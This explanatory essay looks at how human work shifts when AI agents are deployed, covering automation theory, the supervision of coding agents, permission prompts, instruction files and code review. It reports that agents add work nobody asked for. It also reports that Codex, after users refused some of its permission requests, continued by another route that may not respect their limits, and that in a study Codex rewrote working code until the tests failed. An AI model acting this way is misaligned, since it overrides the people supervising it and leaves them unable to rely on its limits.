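# Where human work goes when AI agents are deployed as autonomous

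## Autonomous agents and the human work around them

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that turns a goal into a plan and carries it out over many steps. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, it uses tools to do things such as open web pages, edit files, run programs or issue refunds. Companies now deploy agents to write code, answer customers and run parts of their operations, and often describe them as autonomous. People still do a good deal of work around these agents. Some supervise them, which means instructing them, watching them run, checking their output and taking over the cases that fail. Others repair the damage afterwards, often in a different job from the one the company set out to automate.

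In early 2025 OpenAI demonstrated Operator, an agent for routine online errands, by having it make dinner reservations, call an Uber and buy concert tickets. Axios reported in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) that Operator switched into a "takeover mode" at key moments so that the user could enter a login, payment details or other sensitive information. The demonstration clearly shows how work was divided between agent and user, but it is a poor guide to agents' present limits because they have become far more capable since.

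The user is not the only person involved. The other people in this example are invented, but their roles are ordinary. The restaurant's host notices that a party of nine has a table for six and phones the diner. A contractor in another country reviews the card payment because fraud software flagged it. Someone at the booking site's help desk refunds a deposit that the agent paid twice. An engineer at the company that runs the agent reads a batch of failed bookings and rewrites the agent's instructions for that site. The agent's log shows one completed task, though five people were involved, including the diner.

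### What "autonomous" can mean

"Autonomous" can mean at least three things. The mildest is that an agent acts without approval at each step. Coding agents fit this description. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that receive a task and then plan their own approach, explore the code, run commands and change several files.

A stronger claim is that the agent finishes without help. Operator moved from page to page without approval but handed the payment back to the user. In *AI and the ironies of automation*, a series of blog posts on agents in office work, Friedrichsen describes a common arrangement in which agents write a plan and a person approves it before they execute it. Once they have approval, these agents may finish without help.

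The remaining claim, made by a vendor or an employer, is that the agent needs no staff. Such claims are older than AI agents. *The Humans Working Behind the AI Curtain*, a Harvard Business Review article by the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri, gives examples of companies that advertised AI, such as bots that answer complaints instantly, but paid people at screens to respond to some of the requests. At a bookstore talk that Harvard Law School covered in *the hidden labor supporting algorithms*, Gray said that sellers often present such work as "the magic button of the Internet".

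A company cannot infer the payroll claim from the other two. Suppose an agent closes 90 of every 100 requests alone (a made-up figure). The company still needs people on duty to handle the other ten when they arrive, which may be at night, and it needs somebody to check whether the 90 were closed correctly.

### Work that disappears, moves or appears

When a company deploys an agent, some human work ends. For example, a diner who uses a restaurant-booking agent no longer compares available tables across six websites, and no other person does it instead.

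Deployment relocates other work to a different time, person or employer. A developer who used to notice mistakes while writing code now has to notice them while reading the finished code. A customer who rephrases a complaint three times until the software sorts it correctly is doing what a clerk used to do. In content moderation, the work moves to another employer, or to people without one. Social media companies filter what they can with software and send harder images to workers on task marketplaces. Gray and Suri (2019), in *Ghost Work*, describe one of these workers, a woman in Houston whom they call Joan, who earns about $40 in an average ten-hour day.

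Deploying agents also creates work that did not exist before. Lee (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management, and found that some of them had to explain consequential decisions that an AI system had made. This is new work rather than relocated work, even for a loan officer who has always had to explain refusals. She used to explain her own judgment, and now has to account for a decision that somebody else's software made and that she may have no authority to change. Lee calls this mismatch an accountability-authority asymmetry. The 16 interviews show that this work exists, but not how common it is.

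Friedrichsen's next example is directing agents. A person who used to write code or reports now has to set goals and constraints for a group of agents and correct them through feedback. He compares this to managing staff, and says he has not seen anyone receive leadership training before being left alone with a fleet of agents. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026), a paper on how researchers in human-computer interaction treat labor, adopts the word "patchwork" for the auxiliary human work that AI requires to function as promised.

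To a manager who counts hours only in the job that the agent took over, all of these cases look the same, because those hours fall in each. The difference appears only in net human time: the hours a task still needs once one adds up instructing, monitoring, review, exceptions, cleanup and upkeep, whoever puts them in. (An exception is a case that the agent cannot or should not complete alone.)

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

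Researchers studied this problem in factories and cockpits long before language models existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a designer who considers human operators unreliable and tries to eliminate them, but still leaves them every task the designer could not work out how to automate. Operators are left to monitor whether the system is working and take over when it is not, though nobody chose these tasks because they suit people.

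Taking over control is difficult, partly because the skill it requires fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with very few actions, and the output settles smoothly. Someone who has spent years only watching may overshoot and set the process swinging around its target. The operator then cannot tell whether the odd readings come from the original fault or from the clumsy correction, and has to make further corrections while the workload climbs. Takeovers also tend to happen when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

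Knowledge fades in the same way, because people build it through use and feedback. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. People also need time to get a feel for what a process is doing before they take control. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to do this, but a person who has to step in at once can't.

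Researchers now study lapses of attention in people who watch automated systems as automation complacency. But even an attentive person cannot check a computer's decisions as they happen if it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can. At best, the person can judge whether the decisions look acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear how much that judgment is worth.

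Field studies can check whether Bainbridge's argument holds for AI agents. If it does, the cases that reach people should be harder than the average case used to be, and each should take longer. People should also handle them less well as they get out of practice. Training should cost more as agents improve, since Bainbridge suspected that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, "may need the greatest investment in human operator training".

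Much of the argument depends on time pressure, which limits how far it applies to AI agents. Bainbridge concluded that people who work without such pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A developer can take an afternoon to check an agent's code, but an operator facing a runaway reactor has to act quickly. Friedrichsen accepts the difference but points out that companies buy agents for speed, so a reviewer who has to keep up with superhuman output is also under time pressure. If so, Bainbridge's predictions should hold most firmly for live operations, and how well they hold in offices should depend on the pace that managers demand.

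### Sheridan's five stages

Bainbridge explained why the work left to humans is hard, and the engineer Thomas Sheridan described how that work is organized. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, defines supervisory control as everything done by a human supervisor who interacts with a complex, semiautomatic process through a computer. The name comes from the relation between a boss and a staff, in which the boss gives general directives and receives summaries. The report's simplest example is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the door-open button to override the automatic closing.

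The supervisor's work runs through a cycle of five stages:

- Plan: set goals, and decide what the computer should control and when it should stop.
- Teach: put the plan into the computer as instructions. (The 1984 report has "instruct".)
- Monitor: watch the automatic operation and make small adjustments.
- Intervene: break in to stop a task, start another or handle a fault by hand.
- Learn: draw from the experience whatever will improve the next plan.

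The stages repeat at different speeds. Adjustments during monitoring come in quick succession, an intervention leads back to new instructions after a longer interval, and lessons reach the planning stage slowly. A note on the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) website lists six functions instead of five, adding the diagnosis of problems between monitoring and intervening. Park and colleagues have reworked the cycle into seven stages for coding agents.

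On this account, an agent takes over the execution and leaves the person with the rest of the cycle. Effort at one stage also affects how much work another stage requires. A vague instruction saves ten minutes at first but may require an hour of intervention later. A study that times only one stage can therefore report a large saving or loss that does not hold for the whole task.

In Sheridan and Hennessy's model, one supervisor can serve many subordinate systems, so human hours per task could fall a long way even if no stage disappears. How far they fall should depend partly on trust. Sheridan and Hennessy expected operators who doubt a system to spend much more time checking its low-level functions and, beyond some point, to prefer doing the job themselves. They added that perceived trustworthiness determines this behavior and may differ from actual trustworthiness.

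### Invisible work and ghost work

Unlike the operators in these studies, many of the people who work around agents have no job title or control room. Star and Strauss (1999), in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, hold that no work is inherently visible or invisible. People see work through indicators, such as straining muscles or a finished product, and whoever chooses the indicators affects what counts as work. Nardi (1998), in *A Web on the Wind*, her introduction to the journal issue that carried their article, summarizes three ways work becomes invisible: others treat the worker as a non-person, as happens to domestic servants; the work recedes into the background, as much of nursing does; or managers replace people and tasks with formal or numerical indicators.

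Nardi also recounts a case similar to that of today's customer service agents. Michael Muller studied telephone operators at the American company US West, where managers regarded directory assistance as rote work. The managers had a standard call in mind and overlooked how much real calls varied, and how often operators helped callers work out what they were asking for. The company based its first design for partial automation on the standard call, and the design was poor. Muller and his colleagues then changed which parts of the conversation the machine and the operator handled. The new version did better with customers and operators and saved working time.

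Companies that deploy agents will tend to base their staffing plans on what the agent's software records, such as tasks completed. They will set aside no hours or budget for work outside those records, and service will later get worse because that work isn't being done. Unpaid work is the easiest to overlook. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* distinguishes invisible labor, which produces value for capital, from invisible work, which may be useful to someone without producing such value. Nobody pays the diner who types in a card number for Operator, so a study of wages will miss the time this takes.

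Some of the hidden work is paid, but through channels that keep it out of view. Gray and Suri named it ghost work, human labor that supports apps, websites and AI systems but looks to customers like software. They drew on a five-year study with more than 200 interviews in the United States and India. Ghost work runs through a programming interface that lets software post a task to a person, check the answer and pay for it automatically.

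Gray and Suri's main illustration is an imagined Uber ride in Chicago. The driver has shaved off his beard, his selfie no longer matches the photograph on file, and the software suspends his account. A worker in Hyderabad compares the two pictures while a timer runs down, and clicks "okay" in time for the driver to collect his passenger. The check itself was real, and they estimated that it happened in one of every 100 US pickups, or roughly 13,000 times a day.

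Gray and Suri argued that when software masters one task, engineers move on to the next, and people have to fill the new gap. They called this effect the "paradox of automation's last mile". They disagreed with the engineers who built such systems, who assumed that the workers would disappear once the AI got things right. Applied to agents, Gray and Suri's argument means that human tasks will keep returning in new forms, often done by contractors whom the customer never sees.

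Their fieldwork predates AI agents, and current models can do some of the tasks they chose as examples, such as recognizing a particular style of couch in a photograph. They expected individual tasks to vanish, so this does not refute them. Their argument is weaker on the quantity of work, because new kinds of task can keep appearing while total human hours shrink.

### Supervision as a passing phase

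The engineers' assumption may yet prove right for agents. Software may take over supervision too, in which case moving human work into supervision is only a stage on the way to eliminating it. There are already signs of this. In public Reddit discussions, Park and colleagues found developers handing parts of their supervision to other agents and turning guidance they kept repeating into reusable assets. The idea is also old. Sheridan and Hennessy noted that nuclear plants trigger their main emergency safeguards electronically and leave the follow-up to people.

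A human check is not always the better one, either. Stefano Soatto, a computer scientist at UCLA and Amazon Web Services, told Axios that "not all humans are trustworthy", and Axios itself guessed that the promise of humans in the loop could be a placeholder.

Bainbridge had considered the proposal in 1983. She wrote that rare faults call for automatic alarms, "if necessary even alarms on alarms", but that somebody then has to notice when the alarm system fails. Each added layer moves the person up a level. This is a real objection, but how much work is left at the top depends on whether the layers fail together. If an agent's checker misses one error in ten, and a second checker independently misses one in ten, only one error in a hundred gets past both. If the second checker misses all the same errors as the first, it adds nothing, and this could well happen when both are built on the same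 language model.

People may also stay for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Bainbridge expected them to remain partly because some operations are not worth the cost of automating, and partly because the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component. The workers Lee interviewed had to answer for decisions a machine had made, and they would still have to if the machine were more accurate.

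Evidence can show whether the relocation of human work is temporary or permanent, provided it covers more than one job. If relocation is temporary, human hours per finished task should keep falling as agents improve, counted across every person and employer involved in the task. If it is permanent, hours will fall in the automated job and hold steady or grow elsewhere. Bainbridge's argument also allows for another outcome, in which hours fall steeply but the few that remain go to cases so difficult and rare that hardly anyone has the practice to handle them.

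## Instructing and watching coding agents

Software development is a good place to study the human work that remains, because developers have delegated more to agents than people in other fields. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, covers about a million actions that agents took through the company's programming interface. Nearly half were in software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Coding agents also log prompts, approvals and interruptions, so researchers can count part of the human work instead of relying on interviews alone. The developer who delegated the task does much of the human work before any colleague sees the code.

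### One task in seven stages

Park and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers supervise their usual agents on tasks from their own projects. Each worked for about 40 minutes while thinking aloud, then drew a diagram of how they supervise agents in general. The researchers compared the diagrams with what they had observed and identified seven stages of supervision: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets.

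An invented task shows how the stages connect. A developer wants an agent to add a button that lets customers delete their accounts. She first writes a plan specifying what the button should do, that it must leave old invoices alone, and which tests have to pass. She may revise the plan several times, often with criticism from the agent, until it matches what she wants. Sheridan made teaching a separate stage, but a coding agent can act on the plan as she wrote it, so writing the plan also serves as the first round of teaching.

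Once the agent starts, a developer can monitor it or wait. Developers switch between the two while the agent works. Monitoring means reading the agent's reasoning and watching the commands it runs and the files it changes. The developer can send another prompt without stopping the agent. If she sees that it has misunderstood the whole task, she stops it and goes back to the plan. Waiting means leaving the agent alone, and it has no counterpart in Sheridan's five stages. One participant used the time to plan the next task, and another sometimes watched YouTube.

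When the agent finishes, she reviews the result by reading the changes, running the tests and trying the button herself. Sheridan treated this review as part of monitoring, but the developers treated it as a separate stage. They rarely stopped after one check. Suppose she finds that customers who delete their accounts still get the newsletter. She hadn't mentioned the newsletter in her plan, and she noticed the gap only when she had a working button to try.

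A developer can correct a problem in the agent's code in two ways. She can teach the agent by sending a new prompt that explains the problem, then monitor it or wait for a new result to review. Or she can fix the code herself and go straight back to review. Participants chose the manual fix when the change was small or when they expected further prompting to take longer.

After she accepts the result, the developer may update assets such as the project's instruction file, which agents read before they start work. She could add a rule that deleting an account must also cancel the mailings. This optional stage replaces Sheridan's learning stage, but here the developer writes the lesson down for the agent, so it carries over into the next plan.

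The developers saw Sheridan's scheme before they drew their diagrams, which could have made the diagrams more like it. Waiting and review are among the more convincing results because the developers added them to a scheme that had neither. The sessions were too short to show how people supervise an agent that works for days.

### What supervision demands

Park and colleagues then applied the seven stages to 102 Reddit threads with 12,912 comments, all from the summer of 2026. Three demands came up at several stages.

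Developers had to keep the agent's work in line with what they wanted. Agents changed the criteria partway through or added work nobody had requested. Correcting them repeatedly could make this worse, because in a long session an agent starts to build on its own earlier assumptions. Developers also had to enforce quality standards, since code can pass every test and still be repetitive or hard to maintain. And they had to keep understanding code they were no longer writing. To do so, one developer periodically rewrote a risky function without the agent.

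Developers managed these demands partly by putting more effort into planning. They listed things the agent must not do, named the files it could change, and had it ask about details they had left out. Some reported that a good plan let them wait for the agent instead of monitoring it, in a few cases for days.

When developers handed supervision to other agents, some had models from different companies review each other's work, expecting each model to miss different problems. Others ran separate reviews for security, missing tests and needless complexity, because a reviewing agent told to look for everything tended to give generic advice. One developer who was tired of writing the same review comments turned them into a program that checks for those problems.

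All of these strategies take work, because someone has to write the longer plan, configure the reviewing agents and keep the automatic checks up to date. The developers who posted about them generally thought the effort was worthwhile, but Park and colleagues did not measure how long the work took.

Their counts of Reddit excerpts can't fill that gap because they measure what people discuss. In a sample of 30 threads, the researchers marked 1,114 passages about supervision, of which 366 concerned review, 230 assets, 204 planning, 127 teaching, 74 waiting, 73 monitoring and 40 manual fixes. Developers may write about review because it annoys them, and few people will start a thread about waiting. The researchers had also selected the threads with the most passages about supervision.

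### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a much larger study, examined how developers and agents divide decisions. It covered about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. The study distinguished planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counted as done) from execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

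On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four exchanges, and the agent took around ten actions per prompt. These figures fit the account that agents take over execution and leave people with the rest. But the percentages count every decision equally and don't measure time. A developer who makes few execution decisions may still spend an hour reading what the agent did.

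Users who knew more about the subject got better results. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the transcript showed that the user's goal was met and contained hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users with intermediate knowledge or better. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code written 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

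Knowledge here means understanding the problem, not skill at programming. An accountant who has never used Python would count as an expert if she could specify exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and catch the case it got wrong. People in software occupations had a verified success in 34% of their sessions that produced code, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. So the work that stays with people seems to depend more on understanding the problem than on being able to write the code.

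This result is partly circular. The model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, and it counted users as more expert if they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. A session that happens to go well could therefore make its user look more knowledgeable. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work and similar estimated value, which helps account for experts choosing different tasks but doesn't address this problem.

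The study also found that the share of sessions devoted mainly to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. This category includes bugs that people wrote, so the drop doesn't measure the change in repairs of agents' errors. Other uses also grew faster than repair did. Operating software went from 14% to 21% of sessions, and writing and data analysis together went from about 10% to 20%, so the number of repair sessions may have risen even though their share fell.

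### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's earlier study, from February 2026, looked at how people control the agent while it works. At the time, Claude Code asked for the user's approval before each action by default, but users could switch on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. These trends at first seem to conflict, because people who trust an agent enough to stop approving its actions should have less reason to interrupt it.

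Experienced users can approve fewer actions individually and still interrupt more often, because approving each action and interrupting are alternative ways to correct an agent. Suppose an agent is about to make ten edits, and the fourth is wrong. A newcomer approves three edits and refuses the fourth, so she never has to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run without approving each edit, sees the fourth one happen and stops the agent. Both correct the same mistake, the newcomer with four decisions and the experienced user with one, but he has to be watching at the right moment.

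Anthropic took the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users monitor actively. That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and the people who stay for 750 sessions may have been different from the start. Not every interruption corrects an error. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users were supplying missing context or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% users had received enough help to continue alone.

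The agent also stops on its own, and on complex tasks it does this more often than people interrupt it. Its most common reason, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. It also stopped to ask for a missing password or to clarify a vague request. Answering these questions is part of supervision too, and the developer has to do it when the agent needs an answer, even if they are busy with something else.

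The best sign that agents need less intervention comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Results would probably have worsened if people had merely become careless. However, Claude classified which tasks had succeeded, and employees of the company that makes an agent are not typical users.

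None of these figures includes errors that nobody noticed. If an agent introduces a subtle bug and the developer misses it, the log will show no interruption and perhaps a success, just as it would for flawless work. A fall in interventions can therefore mean that the agent makes fewer mistakes or that people catch fewer of them, and only evidence from after the session can show which. The figures also describe agents working alone for fairly short periods by today's standards. The median turn lasted 45 seconds, though the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

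### Permission prompts

Permission prompts are the most visible form of supervision, and the one software has automated most. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the original default asked for approval of every file write and command, so nobody could start a large task and walk away. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said that having to click every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

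Newer figures suggest that most of this clicking had become routine. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. Yet users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. They seem quite willing to disagree with an agent about the direction of the work.

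A 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. Anthropic tested whether people would catch a harmful one by having a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

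Real developers may do better than this, because the testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. Developers do describe themselves as more careful. Of the 107 who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their diligence, so the true level of care is probably somewhere between the survey and experimental results.

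In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, an automatic check lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for another route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. Here human supervision has disappeared instead of moving elsewhere, because no person now makes most of the decisions that users used to make by clicking.

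Some of the work remains. The developer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that an automatic check is better than constant clicking, but noted that this one still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the company's security results. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions during high-stakes changes to live systems. Saving time on prompts may also create work later. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. These customers may have been more productive anyway, but if auto mode caused the increase, somebody has to review the additional code.

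What people do while the agent runs also matters more when there are fewer prompts. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, and 52.3% said they check the result at the end. About half set limits in advance, for example by closing off certain directories. But 40.2% said they sometimes let an agent run with little monitoring. How closely respondents watched depended on the risk, the agent's past reliability and deadlines. One developer, who had three hours to deliver something, described deciding to test whether the code worked without reading any of it.

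Refusing a request does not always end the need for supervision, either. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It eventually stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether the new route respected the limits behind the refusals. An agent that finds a safe alternative is doing its job, but a person who meant to rule out a whole approach and could refuse only one action has to keep watching.

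### Running several agents at once

Waiting for an agent saves human time only if people can do something else meanwhile, and many developers use the wait to supervise more agents. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers at a Microsoft research organization who regularly did this. They most often ran three agents at once, and usually started another because they were idle while one worked. One developer said that running five or six meant nearly always answering questions or redirecting an agent, which felt like full-time coding again.

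This arrangement adds work that a single agent does not require. The developers had to divide tasks so that agents would not edit the same files, and one found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks in sequence would have. They had to remember what they had told each agent, and half of them kept written logs to do so. They also had to notice when an agent needed them. Requests for clarification were among the signals they missed most consistently, and they would return to a session to find it had been stuck all along.

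Most developers supervise fewer agents than this. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* used 30 days of Claude Code records to count how many sessions each user had open at once. For 84% of users the maximum was one or two, and only 4.7% ever reached four. Several agents were involved in 6.1% of active time. This is consistent with the interviews, because Long and colleagues had recruited people with extensive experience of running more than two. Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, suspects that human attention is the limit, but the records would look the same if most people had not yet tried to run more.

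Better tools can raise the limit somewhat. Long and colleagues built a dashboard that plans which tasks can run together, keeps a record of each session and flags agents that need an answer. They tested it on 16 developers, who each worked on two small projects for up to 20 minutes, one with the dashboard and one without. With the dashboard, the developers completed 63% more tasks per minute and ran about one more agent at peak, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents.

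The test also left out code review and merging, so the 63% measures only how much faster developers got agents to finish their tasks. If the time needed to check the finished work grows in proportion to the output, the saving per task will be much smaller.

### Writing and maintaining instruction files

A developer records the project's rules once, in a file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and the agent reads it at the start of every session. This spreads the work of instructing the agent over many tasks. The developer then has to maintain the file, and that work is easy to overlook when counting the effort spent on any single task.

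In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) looked for these files in 1,000 public repositories (shared stores of a project's code) where people had used coding agents. Two-thirds of the more popular repositories and half of the less popular ones had at least one. Most files contained lists of things to do or avoid, commands for building the software and a description of how the project is organized. On average across the four formats they studied, only about 27% of files included anything about maintenance or when to update the file.

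Different agents read different instruction files, and 42.2% of the popular repositories that had such files kept them in more than one format. The files can become inconsistent. In Dawarich, an open-source app for tracking location history, one file specifies a tool called Prettier for checking code formatting, and another requires one called Biome. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of corresponding sections and judged that 16.1% would lead agents to behave differently. Some of these differences may be deliberate, since half of all the pairs applied to different parts of a project.

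One person usually maintains the file, and estimates of how often they edit it vary widely. Shanto and colleagues found only one recorded edit for 40.4% of the files whose histories they examined. But their records came from pull requests submitted by agents, so they would miss edits that people made by hand. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of such files never changed after creation. By contrast, *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites research on other rule files for agents, where developers had later edited four out of five sets of instructions. The developers said they did this mainly to correct the agent's errors, usually by adding another prohibition.

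The type of file also seems to matter. In Shanto and colleagues' data, 65.2% of edits to CLAUDE.md files accompanied changes to the code. Nearly half of the edits to instruction files for GitHub Copilot, another coding agent, came within two weeks of an agent's pull request that had failed or needed heavy review. Failed tasks may therefore create upkeep work later for many Copilot users, though the timing alone does not prove that the failures prompted the edits.

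If a team neglects the file, agents can write code that conflicts with the rest of the project. Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and the existing code used another, as happens when a team changes its practice and forgets to update the file. They had Claude Code and Codex add a feature to each. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs, but mostly followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed.

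Xu and Wu attribute this to how agents rank what they read. The model receives an instruction file as an instruction but existing code as tool output, and developers train models to give tool output less authority so that text hidden in a web page cannot hijack them. As a remedy, Xu and Wu tested adding one sentence to the user's own instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation and to report the conflict. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and Codex stopped rewriting working code.

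It is less clear how much work a well-kept file saves. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) cites a study which found that such files do not generally raise agents' task completion rates and add over 20% to the cost of running the model. Completion is a narrow test, because a team may keep the file mainly so that new code matches its conventions and reviewers have less to correct. Xu and Wu tested their sentence only where the file was out of date. In a project halfway through adopting a new convention, the file may be right while most of the code is old, and somebody still has to tell the agent which one to follow.

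## Reviewing the code that agents write

A developer who accepts an agent's work usually submits it as a pull request, which a colleague reads before it joins the shared code. Code review goes back to the formal inspections that Michael Fagan described at IBM in 1976. Most teams now do it informally, by commenting next to the changed lines. It takes up 10% to 15% of working hours at large organizations, according to *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026), which argues that agents should take over most of it.

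### What review is for

Teams review code partly to find defects before customers do. Review also spreads knowledge, because authors learn from the comments and reviewers find out what has changed in code they may have to fix later. And it assigns responsibility, since a second named person has agreed to the change.

Finding defects may be what code review does least well. Monperrus cites research at Microsoft in which reviewers mostly commented on style, made small improvements and asked what the author had intended, but seldom caught deep logic errors. An agent that finds bugs could therefore replace one part of review and leave the rest undone.

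Reviewers could also keep up because writing code was slow. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) points out that a plausible contribution used to take project knowledge and sustained effort, which limited how many a reviewer received. Suppose a change takes four hours to write and half an hour to review, so one full-time reviewer can keep up with eight writers. If agents cut the writing time to one hour, the same reviewer can keep up with only two.

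Agents' code can be harder to review, too. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) analyzed a sample of 3,100 articles and Reddit threads to learn what developers think is happening. Many said that agents' code looks polished, which lowers a reviewer's guard. Others said that no person had formed the intention behind the code, so reviewers couldn't ask anyone why it was written that way. One developer felt "more drained than I'd be after twice as long actually writing code". Agarwal and colleagues present these opinions as hypotheses for others to test.

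### A mandate to double output

The most detailed measurements come from a mid-sized firm that sells customer support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed engineers a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the firm from January 2024 to April 2026. The firm put no limit on spending on AI tools and encouraged experiments, so the paper treats its results as an upper bound on what a typical company would see.

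It took ten months to reach the target. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. But the models improved over that period and everyone was under pressure to meet the target, so the raw increase doesn't show how much each developer gained by adopting AI.

He and his colleagues therefore compared each developer with her own past. Suppose a developer submits 20 pull requests a month until she starts using an AI tool in September, and 26 a month afterwards. Over the same period, her colleagues whose use of AI does not change go from 20 to 22. The estimated effect of adopting AI is then four extra pull requests a month instead of six, because she would probably have gained two anyway. Developers started in different months, so the researchers could make this comparison many times, and a single event at the firm is unlikely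 to explain the result.

Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI. It was higher among those who had used AI more, and by April 2026 it had reached about 1.5 times the earlier level. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, while light users saw no increase. The rest of the doubling occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, and AI may or may not have caused it. Developers also chose when to adopt the tools, and two stricter versions of the comparison gave smaller, less certain effects.

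The cause matters less for reviewers, who had to deal with the extra pull requests either way. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers had not reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, which would have been quicker to review.

### Where the reviewing went

The firm's number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of 1.5, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The lines of code per reviewer probably more than doubled.

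The firm coped mainly by automating review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the share that a person approved without writing anything stayed at about half.

The percentages are misleading about how much reviewing people did because the total grew so much. The table below applies them to an imaginary 100 pull requests and 10 reviewers in early 2025, which grow to 310 pull requests and 15 reviewers.

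| | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |
| Reviewers | 10 | 15 | 1.5 times |
| A person reviewed it | 89 | 211 | 2.4 times |
| A person wrote a comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Silent approval | about 50 | about 150 | about 3 times |
| No human review | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
| An AI reviewer checked it | 19 | 260 | 14 times |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, even though the share they reviewed had fallen. Each reviewer still commented on about four, and almost all of the extra reviews per person were silent approvals. He et al. found the same pattern for the median reviewer, whose commented reviews stayed at about three a month while silent approvals roughly doubled.

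The record of a silent approval looks the same whether the reviewer read the change carefully for an hour or glanced at it for two seconds. But reviewers would have needed about twice as much time to keep reading every change as carefully as before.

Pull requests that received a written human review also remained slow. Before volume rose, the slowest tenth of them took more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The firm's overall times recovered because more changes skipped written human review, some of them through a new system of AI review and automatic approval. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those the firm labeled AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging.

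### What reverts and follow-up fixes leave out

Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier one, made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before. That share should have risen if thinner review had let many more bugs through. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature there. He et al. take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

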